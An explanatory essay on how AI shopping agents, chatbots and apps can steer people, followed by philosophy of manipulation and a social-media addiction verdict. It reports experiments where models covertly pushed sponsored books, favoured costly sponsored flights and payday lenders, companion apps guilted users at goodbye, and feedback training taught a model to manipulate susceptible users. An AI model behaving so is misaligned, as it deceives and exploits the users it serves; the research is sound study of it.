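OpenAI and Meta now offer agents that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), its agent, Muse, can browse shops, negotiate and pay, but asks the user before it buys anything. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in the first six weeks. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026).

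OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can buy things through a digital wallet that the company launched in November for American subscribers to its Pro plan. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele (2026), *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). This should prevent purchases that the user doesn't want at all, but it helps less when the agent's shortlist is poor, because the agent's pick works like a default and the user may never see the alternatives.

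Muse carries no advertisements, and Meta says it keeps conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026) points out that Meta could revoke this promise. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. If the fee were 5 per cent, Meta would earn $2 from a $40 kettle, $4.50 from a $90 kettle, and nothing if Muse advised the user to keep the old one. Meta would therefore have a reason to want Muse to favour more expensive products even if every seller paid the same rate, though this isn't evidence that Muse does so.

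### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot could steer shoppers if a company told it to. They promised 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books a free book of their choice from a catalogue of 5,495, and treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

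In two groups, the software only put the sponsored books first. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. In another, the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
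|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference by itself, but when the chatbot tried to persuade people, the share choosing sponsored books rose by 34 percentage points. The five models had similar effects.

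Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3 per cent of people in the openly persuasive chat noticed any bias, although those who did usually named the right books. When the persuasion was hidden, 14.6 per cent noticed bias.

The labels may have helped a little. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2 per cent without labels to 55.5 per cent with them. That fall could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall of about 12 points. This comparison is slightly weaker than the others because the researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one. Even so, more than half of the people who were shown both a warning and labels chose a sponsored book. Readers can learn from a label that somebody paid for a recommendation,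 but not that the chatbot has been playing down everything else.

The models described sponsored books at greater length and added more caveats to the others. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model's descriptions of the alternatives were lukewarm, though the researchers didn't vary this separately, so they can't be sure it was the cause. Outright false claims were rare, so a law against lying in advertisements would miss most of this persuasion.

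After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. But roughly two thirds of participants took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most of them can't have wanted their book very much. Keeping the book also shows only that someone preferred it to a dollar, not that they preferred it to the book they would otherwise have picked.

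The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points. That was roughly a seventh of those who had kept it, so most still did. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. The labels may not have made them realise how the chatbot was influencing them, or hearing the experiment described as manipulation may have made some of them want to object.

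The experiment shows what a company could do, not what ChatGPT or any other service does now. The books were free, so nobody risked paying too much. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid people the price instead, but participants didn't know this when they chose.) A real advertiser would aim each book at likely readers, which might make persuasion more effective but would also leave more people with a book they liked. Each person shopped only once, so the experiment can't show whether people learn to distrust a chatbot whose recommendations disappoint them, or whether any acquired a lasting taste for the sort of book it promoted.

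### How models respond to a sponsor's instructions

A company's chatbot may steer customers toward sponsored products without being ordered to persuade anyone. Addison Wu and colleagues (2026) had models act as a travel-booking assistant and told them only that the site had sponsors to favour. Most of the 23 models tended to recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as another on a similar schedule. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the expensive flight in 47 per cent of trials, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. That average depends on how the replies are classified, and was as high as 71 per cent when the researchers had other models judge the same replies.

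Even when the user had already asked to book the cheaper flight, the models brought up the sponsored one in more than 40 per cent of trials, usually without clearly disclosing that it was sponsored.

The size of the site's commission had little effect on GPT-3.5's recommendations, and the researchers didn't vary it for any other model. The user's wealth had a much larger effect. GPT-3.5 recommended the expensive flight in 10 to 15 per cent of trials when the user had $500, and in about 90 per cent when the user had $200,000. This gives poor travellers some protection, but a user who mentions her income may get worse advice because of it.

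Poor users had no such protection in another test. The sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high interest. When a user said they were in financial trouble, OpenAI's two models mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted these replies with a keyword search, which could also count warnings against such loans, but they found almost no warnings in a check of 30 replies. This is the most worrying result, because a bad loan can do far more harm than an expensive flight.

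Maier and colleagues also tested a short request that an ordinary user could add, asking the chatbot to list all the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47 to 1 per cent with the open models, and from 53 per cent to zero with OpenAI's. When the researchers instead changed the site's own instructions to put the customer first, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 45 to 26 per cent.

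The study's title attributes most of the effect to the table, but the request also told the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, worked nearly as well, at 2 per cent. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser left the rate at 20 per cent. Someone who can state a rule such as "cheapest" has already made much of the decision. Stating a rule is easy for flights but much harder for novels or mattresses, where she may be asking because she doesn't know what to look for. A table also can't include a flight that the site never showed the model.

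### Whether agents are easier to fool than people

An AI agent that shops for someone can also be open to influence. Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop, asked several models to choose products in it, and randomly varied the prices, ratings, labels and positions on the page. Every model favoured the top row, though different models preferred different columns. Agents were less likely to buy products marked as sponsored and more likely to buy ones the shop endorsed. The researchers also had another AI make small changes to product descriptions to suit the agents, which sometimes increased a product's sales substantially.

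Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

Newer models may have lost these particular habits, and people also favour whatever is at the top of a page. But human shoppers differ from one another, whereas millions of people may use the same agent. A phrase that persuades one shopper in fifty helps a seller a little, but one that gets a popular agent to choose a product may sway the purchases of most of that agent's users at once. The seller can also test thousands of phrases on a copy of the model before trying one in a real shop. Advertising aimed at agents already exists, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver it through a standard connection between AI models and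 outside tools.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

A company can also earn money by keeping people talking to its chatbot, because longer conversations leave more room for advertisements and reveal more about the user. Fortune (2025) quoted Bender, a critic of Meta's policy, who worried that chatbots would start nudging people to disclose things that make them easier to target. The best evidence that chatbots try to keep people talking comes from companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner.

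In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how six companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 200 conversations with each app, chatting for a while before saying it was leaving. About 37 per cent of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the departure. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret or photograph the user would miss, and a few role-played grabbing the user's arm. One app never used such tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

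The researchers then tried the same tactics on about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though this multiple exaggerates the effect because hardly anyone replies to an ordinary farewell. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the more coercive messages also made them more likely to say they would leave the app. As with clickbait on Facebook, a company that judged by early results might keep a tactic that later loses it customers.

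The audit can't show whether the companies wanted their apps to behave this way. The models may have learned clingy replies to goodbyes from fiction, or from training that rewarded long conversations.

### Flattery learned from feedback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Its tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

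Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues had described a worse version of this problem in 2024, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. In one case the model learned to encourage a recovering addict to take drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

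An example with invented numbers shows why training can lead to this. Suppose an honest answer gets a thumbs-up from 60 per cent of users, while a manipulative answer gets one from 90 per cent of susceptible users but only 20 per cent of the others.

| Strategy | Average approval, if 2% of users are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 21.4% |
| Manipulative only with susceptible users | 60.6% |

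Training that rewards approval favours manipulating only the susceptible users, if the model can tell them from the rest. The company would see a slightly higher average rating and no sign of harm. Ordinary checks might also miss the manipulation, since 98 per cent of conversations would look fine. Williams and colleagues found that extra safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, sometimes helped but sometimes taught the model subtler manipulation. However, their users were simulated, and the researchers gave some of them the weaknesses that the model learned to exploit.

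Later research has tested flattery on real people. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. These findings support an important part of Williams and colleagues' argument by showing that real users reward answers that may be bad for them. They don't show that any commercial model has learned to single out susceptible people.

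There is less evidence on what months of conversation do. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But people decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. To find out which causes which, a company could randomly give some users a chatbot that ends conversations naturally and give others one that always asks another question, then let everyone choose which to keep.

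### An assistant that protects the buyer

The same technology could counter many of the sales techniques that work on tired or hurried people. An agent can add up a ticket's hidden fees before its user gets attached to a seat, and click through four pages of obstacles to cancel a membership. OpenAI's examples in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include spotting an unexpected rise in an internet bill and claiming a refund on a television whose price has since dropped by $300. OpenAI is describing its own product, and it gives no measurements of how much people save.

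If enough people had such agents, honest sellers might do better too. In the earlier video-editing example, the seller charging $4 relied on half its customers forgetting to cancel. If everyone's agent cancelled in time, that seller would lose $6 on each customer, and the honest seller's price of $10 could compete. Sellers that rely on forgetfulness therefore have a reason to block agents. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers already ban them, though a shop may also have better reasons, such as preventing fraud or mistaken orders.

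Whether an assistant protects buyers will depend partly on who pays for it. A company earns the same monthly fee whatever a subscriber buys, but any commission it earns depends on her purchases. Subscriptions don't remove every conflict, since a company can charge both users and sellers. If only people who pay get neutral advice, those who can't afford it will be left with assistants that have more reason to steer them.

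A company could find out whether commissions influence its agent by hiding them from the model for a random half of users. If people in the other half bought more from sellers that paid higher commissions, the agent would be steering them. This wouldn't catch a bias the model had already acquired in training, so independent researchers would need a broader test as well. They could recruit several thousand people about to buy a washing machine or an internet contract with their own money. Some would shop as usual, some would use a commercial agent, and some would use an agent with no commercial ties.

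After a year, the researchers would compare what each group had paid, including fees and renewals, and offer everyone a free exchange for the best alternative that had been available. If people with the commercial agent paid less for equally good products than those who shopped alone, but more than those with the independent agent, the commercial agent would be protecting them from other sellers while keeping part of the savings for its owner.

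## What makes commercial or political influence wrong

A year of bills could show that a commercial agent had cost its user money, but the size of an effect doesn't settle whether the influence was wrong. The user might object to secret steering even if it cost her nothing, and have no complaint about an honest advertisement that led her to spend more. Philosophers often ask instead whether the influence was manipulation, which they usually distinguish from honest argument and from force. They disagree about how to define manipulation, and three invented cases help show where the definitions differ.

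- A perfume commercial shows a woman walking into a crowded party, where everyone turns to look at her. It contains no information about the scent.
- A video app's software has learned that one user, who gets up at six, rarely stops watching if she starts late at night. It sends her a notification at 11.15 most evenings.
- A campaign uses personal data to find voters who are prone to anxiety. It tells them, truthfully, that burglaries in their city rose by 10 per cent last year, and doesn't send the message to anyone else.

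### Whether people endorse their own desires

In *Advertising and behavior control* (1982), the philosopher Robert Arrington argued that advertisers largely don't violate people's autonomy. He agreed with Hayek that a desire can be a person's own even if it came from outside, and argued that this depends on whether the person wants to have it. He took this idea from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. A kleptomaniac wants to steal but wishes he didn't, so the desire isn't truly his. Arrington thought people rarely feel this way about the desires they get from advertising, and pointed out that he often bought the same product again without regret.

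By this test, the perfume commercial isn't wrong if the buyer is content to want the perfume. Arrington also denied that the buyer pays for an illusion. If she wants to feel admired and the perfume makes her feel that way, she gets what she paid for. The anxious voter presumably also accepts her wish to be safe from burglars. But the app's user may wish she didn't want to watch videos at midnight, like the people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who set limits on their phones. If so, the app leads her to act on a desire that isn't really hers.

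The test is limited because going back without regret shows only that a buyer hasn't rejected a desire, and she may never have thought about it. Advertising could also change her second-order desires, so that she approves of the new taste only because the advertising worked so well.

In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), Roger Crisp replied to Arrington that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and causes desires in a way that removes the possibility of a decision. If he is right, a buyer's later approval doesn't restore that possibility. His description fits subliminal advertising better than the perfume commercial, whose viewers know it is an advertisement and mostly don't buy the perfume. Crisp could answer that deciding whether to buy something isn't the same as deciding whether to want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's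 *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, notes that people greatly exaggerate how well subliminal advertising works. *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy* finds the usual idea of autonomy in this debate too shallow and turns to Kant for a better one.

Arrington also had tests for compulsion and control. He thought people act compulsively if they know a good reason not to do something and do it anyway, such as buying a sports car while knowing that their family will then go hungry. The app's user meets this test whenever she remembers her alarm and keeps watching, but so does a dieter who takes a second slice of cake. Control requires an intention to bring about everything necessary for the purchase. Advertisers normally rely on desires that people already have, such as the wish to look young, so Arrington concluded that they only influence people. But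 a con man also relies on his victim's existing greed. Arrington could call that deception, which he treated as a separate question, but the late-night notifications deceive nobody and still rely on a weakness the user already has.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberately imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision. Persuasion offers people reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but in both cases they know what is happening. Manipulation keeps them from understanding why they act as they do. It is more worrying when it exploits a weakness or targets one person, but neither is essential.

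The perfume commercial would mostly pass this test, because viewers know that someone is trying to sell them perfume and can guess why the commercial shows a party. It would be different if the company had paid for the bottle to appear in a film without telling the audience. The notification would probably fail, since the user doesn't know why it comes at 11.15. Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked document, reported in 2017, that supposedly described how advertisers could reach Facebook users as young as 14 when they felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied offering this, but Susser and colleagues have no doubt that it would be manipulative. They are more lenient about Uber's practice of lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, because drivers can see it happening. Autoplay would presumably pass for the same reason, though it may keep the user awake as long as the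 notification does.

The political message is a wrongful influence even though it is true. Susser and colleagues judge Cambridge Analytica's advertisements wrongful too, because voters were unlikely to know that the company had tailored the advertisements to them. They leave open whether the advertisements worked.

An obvious difficulty is that some manipulation is open. A son may see exactly what his mother is doing when she makes him feel guilty for not visiting. Susser and colleagues answer with the example of a martini lover who shouldn't drink and whose friends parade martinis in front of her. If she can't resist, they say, her friends have coerced her. If she can but doesn't, she has given in to a bad reason. Either way, she knows what is going on and the decision is hers. In another version, her friends secretly make sure she sees articles about the calories in alcohol, and she decides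 not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, although she makes the better choice by her own standards. But it is odd to call parading drinks in front of someone coercion, and most people would still say the mother was manipulating her son.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked how much people need to know about an influence before it stops being hidden. Smokers who see a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, for example, don't know the psychology behind it. Susser and colleagues reply that the influence isn't hidden, because smokers correctly assume health officials want to put them off smoking. It would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to get smokers to drink instead.

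On this view, the campaign could make its message acceptable by explaining that it had picked people who seemed anxious. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, doubt that disclosure is enough, because many biases still affect people who know about them. The sponsored-books experiment gives them some support, since the chatbot still steered many people who had seen a warning and labels.

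### Faulty beliefs and feelings

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle treated manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also be faulty if it dwells on things that matter less to the choice.

Suppose burglars broke into 10 of every 1,000 homes two years ago and 11 of every 1,000 last year. A political campaign can truthfully report a rise of 10 per cent. A voter who responds by checking her locks is reasonably afraid. She is too afraid if she lies awake listening for burglars, and her attention is misdirected if she forgets about a hospital closure that affects her much more. Sending the message only to people who already worry too much suggests that the campaign wanted such a reaction.

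Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines what counts as faulty. Noggle originally used the influencer's own standard, so a campaigner who honestly felt the exaggerated fear she spread wouldn't be manipulating anyone. Others use an objective standard, under which she might be. The perfume commercial would be manipulative if its makers wanted viewers to believe that strangers would turn and stare at them, but few viewers are likely to believe that. If viewers simply enjoy associating the perfume with that kind of attention, it is hard to say what is faulty.

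The late-night user has no false beliefs, since she knows what time it is and that she will be sorry tomorrow. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader account, in which manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. This would cover the notifications. It may not cover nagging, since a parent who buys a phone to get some peace may be making a sensible trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this part of the account will hold up.

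The calorie articles that the martini lover's friends secretly supplied are another difficulty for Noggle, because they gave her true beliefs and a good reason. A defender of Noggle could say that the friends were sneaky but not manipulative. In that case, Noggle may be describing one wrong and Susser and colleagues another, though the two often occur together.

### Too little reflection

Sunstein, who introduced the term "nudge" with the economist Richard Thaler, wrote in 2016 that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" someone's capacity for reflection (quoted by Susser and colleagues). The notifications do badly by this standard because they arrive when that capacity is weakest. The perfume commercial hardly engages it, but choosing a scent may not need much reflection. The political message falls in between, because it gives voters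 a fact to think about, but the campaign chose those voters for their anxiety.

Much depends on the word "sufficiently". It doesn't seem manipulative to use a photograph of a car crash to persuade a driver to stop texting, even if it tells him nothing new, or to dress well for an interview in the hope of making an impression that one good suit can't justify.

Susser and colleagues raise another problem for Sunstein's definition, which counts influence as manipulation when it does not give sufficient attention to a person's capacity for reflection. Sunstein thinks it might be right to manipulate a kidnapper to free a hostage. But if this is right, the kidnapper's capacity for reflection seems to have received all the attention it deserved, so by Sunstein's definition nobody manipulated him. Sunstein could reply that "sufficient" means enough for a reflective choice, regardless of what the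 kidnapper deserves. In his 2025 book on manipulation, he doubts that a precise definition can capture everything people mean by the word, but he thinks an approximate one is good enough for the legal right he proposes against certain kinds of manipulation.

### Indifference to reasons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk holds that an influencer manipulates someone by using a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for that person to do what the influencer wants. The influencer needn't hide anything or intend to cause a mistake.

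The video app is a clear case, because its software picks whatever time leads to the most viewing, whether or not the user has any reason to watch. The perfume company is manipulating people if it chose the party scene only because it sold the most bottles in tests. Whether the campaign is manipulating anxious voters depends on why it chose them. It may have found that many of them live on streets where burglaries have risen, and so have good reason to want the information. But if it chose them because tests showed that they respond to anything frightening, it is manipulating them, even though the message is the same.

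Klenk's definition may cover too much. A charity that tests two honest letters and sends the one that raises more money may never ask why it worked, yet few people would call that manipulation. Klenk's defenders could reply that carelessness comes in degrees, and that a charity that has checked both letters for accuracy has already taken some care over its donors' reasons.

### Who answers for software

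All these accounts give some reason to condemn the late-night notifications, but perhaps nobody at the company decided to send them at that hour. The software may have tried many times of day and kept the one that worked best. Susser and colleagues think manipulation has to be intentional. People expect chance events to affect them in ways they don't notice, but they don't expect someone to meddle secretly with their decisions. On a strict reading of this view, then, the app hasn't manipulated its user.

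The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to avoid that conclusion. Perhaps manipulation needs no intention, or perhaps software can manipulate only in a looser sense. Or perhaps software manipulates people if its designers took too little care to prevent this. Even human manipulators don't always know what they are doing. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to.

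Whichever word is right, people and companies have to answer for the result, because software can't apologise or pay compensation. A company that rewards its software for viewing time has chosen the goal, even if it didn't choose the method. It may have a fair excuse at first, if it couldn't have foreseen the method the software would find. It loses that excuse once it can see in its own data that people who get late notifications often turn them off the next morning, because it is then choosing to keep sending them.

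Several parties may share the responsibility. Suppose a campaign asks a platform for as many responses as possible, and the platform's software targets anxious voters because they respond most, though the campaign never requested this. The campaign wrote the message and gains from it, but only the platform can see the pattern in the targeting. The platform should therefore check for such patterns, and the campaign should at least ask about them. If each could excuse itself by blaming the other, voters would have nobody to complain to.

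### Wrongs that don't depend on manipulation

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. Even if she is mistaken, some objections to how feeds, sellers and political campaigns influence people don't depend on the definition of manipulation.

Benn and Lazar think the most serious objections concern power. They accept that targeted advertising rarely has much effect on any one person. But if the burglary message reaches a million anxious voters and wins over one in 500, the campaign gains 2,000 votes, even though each voter was very unlikely to change hers. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation", because it works by chance on individuals but reliably on large groups. They argue that it wrongs each person only slightly, since an attempt that will probably fail shows less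 disrespect than one that is sure to work. They think the greater problem is that it lets a few people influence whole populations.

Benn and Lazar make a similar argument about data. One person's viewing records are almost worthless, so it is hard to say that an app exploits her by giving her free videos in exchange. But everyone's records together are extremely valuable, and users would have demanded a greater share of the benefits and control if they had been able to bargain as a group. Their example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when executives at Apple and Google, rather than elected officials, decided how to weigh privacy against public health in the use of location data.

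This objection would apply to the video app even if all its users loved it, but it doesn't show what a fairer arrangement would look like. Newspaper owners have long had similar influence, and Benn and Lazar themselves warn that governments can abuse large collections of data. They say nobody has an individual right to a particular distribution of power, so citizens have to decide the matter together.

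A seller can also take unfair advantage of someone without hiding anything. A lender who openly charges a desperate man 400 per cent interest may still leave him better off than he would be without the loan. The complaint is that the lender keeps most of the benefit because the man needs the money too badly to refuse. Banning the loan could leave him with nothing, so the complaint supports giving him other options more than it supports a ban. Susser and colleagues add that disadvantages can reinforce one another. Some American communities of colour face more surveillance than white ones, which gives companies more information about their residents' weaknesses.

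Children have even less protection. A six-year-old may not realise that a commercial is meant to sell her something, so its purpose can be hidden from her even if it is obvious to her parents. She also has few settled values to help her accept or reject a new desire, which makes Arrington's test hard to apply. We can reasonably expect adults to resist some advertising, but a company that targets young children profits from their inability to resist it.

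Targeted political messages can harm people who never see them. If a campaign warns only some voters about burglary, an opponent who doesn't know about the warning can't point out that there were twice as many burglaries ten years ago, and neighbours can't discuss a claim that only one of them has heard. The campaign also fails to treat voters as equals if it gives some of them arguments about taxes and hospitals, and others only a reason to be afraid. Publishing each message with a description of its audience would largely solve the problem of secrecy, but not that of unequal treatment.

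Benn and Lazar describe another harm to public debate. People tend to think targeted messages work on others but not on themselves. If they believe their opponents' views come from manipulation, they have less reason to listen to those opponents. This can happen even if the messages don't work, so critics who exaggerate the power of advertising may make it worse, and Cambridge Analytica's boasts may have done more of this damage than its advertisements did.

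### When people come to approve of the change

Suppose a year later the influence has changed what all three people want. The buyer loves the perfume, the app's user enjoys staying up until one, and the voter thinks crime is the most important issue. Whether they are better off depends on the standard we use to judge that.

| Standard | Perfume | Video app | Political message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | No benefit, since she didn't want perfume | Harm, since she wanted to sleep | Harm, if she cared most about hospitals |
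| Later preferences | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
| Informed endorsement | Benefit, if she still prefers it after trying other scents and learning how the commercial worked | Benefit, if she would choose late nights again after a month of normal sleep | Benefit, if she still puts crime first after seeing the ten-year trend |
| Fairness of the process | Probably fair, since she knew someone was trying to sell to her | Unfair, since the app reached her when she was least able to refuse | Doubtful, since she didn't know why she received it |

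If we judge influence by the preferences people had before it, a teacher who gave a pupil an unexpected love of poetry would also count as having done wrong. Using their later preferences instead would excuse any influence that changes people thoroughly enough. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in their formal models.

Informed endorsement avoids the worst problems of both. Arrington discusses David Braybrooke's version, which holds that consumers might want quite different things if they had more objective information, less confusing advertisements and a wider choice. Arrington called this claim empty because anyone would want different things in a different world. Immortal people, for example, wouldn't want to look young. But a buyer can smell another perfume, even though she can't become immortal, and if she then prefers it, she has learned something about what she likes.

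Arrington's other objection is harder to answer. Nobody can know every fact about a product, so an informed choice can require knowing only the relevant ones. He thought a buyer's existing desires determine which facts are relevant. If advertising has changed those desires, it may also have changed which facts she considers relevant. Someone whose values have changed completely might endorse the change no matter what she learns.

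Judging the process avoids this problem. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. People care about making their own decisions as well as about the results. But a fair process doesn't guarantee a good result, since it can leave someone with a taste for cigarettes. An unfair process can also benefit someone, as when a teacher manipulates a student into taking a course that opens up a new career.

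Of the last two standards, informed endorsement is the better guide to whether someone has gained, and the process is the better guide to whether anyone has wronged her. A woman whose father tricked her into going to medical school may love being a doctor and still resent the trick. Similarly, the user's approval a year later is some evidence that she is better off, but it doesn't excuse the company, which couldn't have known she would come to approve and would have sent the notifications either way.

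### In defence of persuasion

Defenders of persuasion can start from Hayek's point that people learn most of their wants from others. If advertisers didn't teach a buyer what to admire, her friends might, and they wouldn't ask her permission either. Arrington cites Theodore Levitt, a professor at Harvard Business School, who compared advertising to poetry and to the decoration of temples. Levitt thought people buy cosmetics for hope and adventure, and would enjoy the products less if advertisements described only their ingredients and effects.

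Ordinary life is also full of influence that isn't argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sarah Buss, who argues that manipulation usually leaves people free to choose and that courtship would hardly be possible without it. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use it to put one another at ease. These arguments are a good defence of the perfume commercial but a weaker one of the video app, because the app keeps records of when people are too tired to refuse, which someone flirting at a party doesn't do.

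The app's owner could add that a notification has to arrive at some time, but that doesn't justify choosing the hour when she is weakest. Defenders of nudges argue similarly that a canteen has to put something at eye level. The encyclopedia answers that passengers on a crowded underground train can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who takes advantage of it to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

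Critics of advertising are also accused of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Gray, writing for the Centre for Independent Studies (2015), an Australian think tank, warned that people who want to restrict advertising would impose their own idea of the good life on everyone else and shift responsibility from individuals to the state, though he accepted that some limits are necessary. Sarah Skwire accused Akerlof and Shiller of "contempt" for the decisions of people poorer than themselves, because they treated choices they disagreed with as signs of manipulation. Whether or not this is fair to them, the mistake is easy to make. For example, a woman on a low income who spends $60 on perfume may be making an informed choice.

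Paternalism is a particular danger in politics. A voter may be anxious because burglars broke into the flat next door. Withholding true crime figures to spare her nerves would mean deciding which facts she can handle, and so failing to treat her as an equal citizen. Campaigners also sometimes need to frighten people about real dangers, such as a dam that might fail. The better objections to the burglary message are that the campaign hid it from everyone else and didn't tell voters why they received it.

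Those objections aren't paternalistic, because they partly concern other people and don't assume that anyone knows better than the voter. A limit on late notifications needn't be paternalistic either, if it enforces what the user decided in the morning. To find out what she wants, the company could show her at lunchtime how long she stayed up after each of last month's notifications. It could then ask whether to keep sending them. If she says yes, anyone who still wants to stop them needs a reason to disregard her answer. Her being twelve would be a good reason, but the fact that she could be reading a novel instead would not.

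## What courts and legislators have restricted

Courts and legislators have gone furthest in protecting children, whose consent carries the least weight. The main rules restrict particular designs, uses of data or target audiences. Few of them forbid anyone to change what people want, and each rests on assumptions about how influence works.

### Features that prolong use

A Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had designed their services negligently and failed to warn of the danger to children. Lawyers for the plaintiff, whom they called Kaley, said that endless feeds, autoplay and notifications had hooked her after she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million to punish the companies, and made Meta responsible for 70 per cent of the total, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram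 and YouTube liable*.

Besides Instagram's milestones for daily use, her lawyers showed jurors a 2018 document arguing that the company had to bring children in as "tweens" if it wanted to win with teenagers. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted more of young people's time, but weaker evidence of what made Kaley ill. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day watching its short videos. But her lawyers had to show only that the services were a "substantial factor" in the harm, and only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies have appealed.

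The appeals may depend on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Because of this law, jurors had to ignore the posts and videos Kaley had seen and consider only the design. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that the two can't be separated, since nobody would become addicted to Instagram if every video showed paint drying, even with autoplay and an endless feed. It quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who says that choosing how to present other people's posts is an editorial decision. The article also warns that plaintiffs could use the design argument against small forums, which also have to put posts in some order.

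The paint example shows that a feature needs appealing content to have an effect, but not that the feature contributes nothing. Suppose people watch paint drying for one minute with or without autoplay, but watch ordinary videos for 40 minutes without it and 60 minutes with it. The videos are the same, so the extra 20 minutes come from autoplay. A platform could measure this by switching autoplay off for randomly chosen users. But that experiment can't show how much autoplay affected one particular woman as a child, so it is reasonable to fear that juries will blame design for the effects of content.

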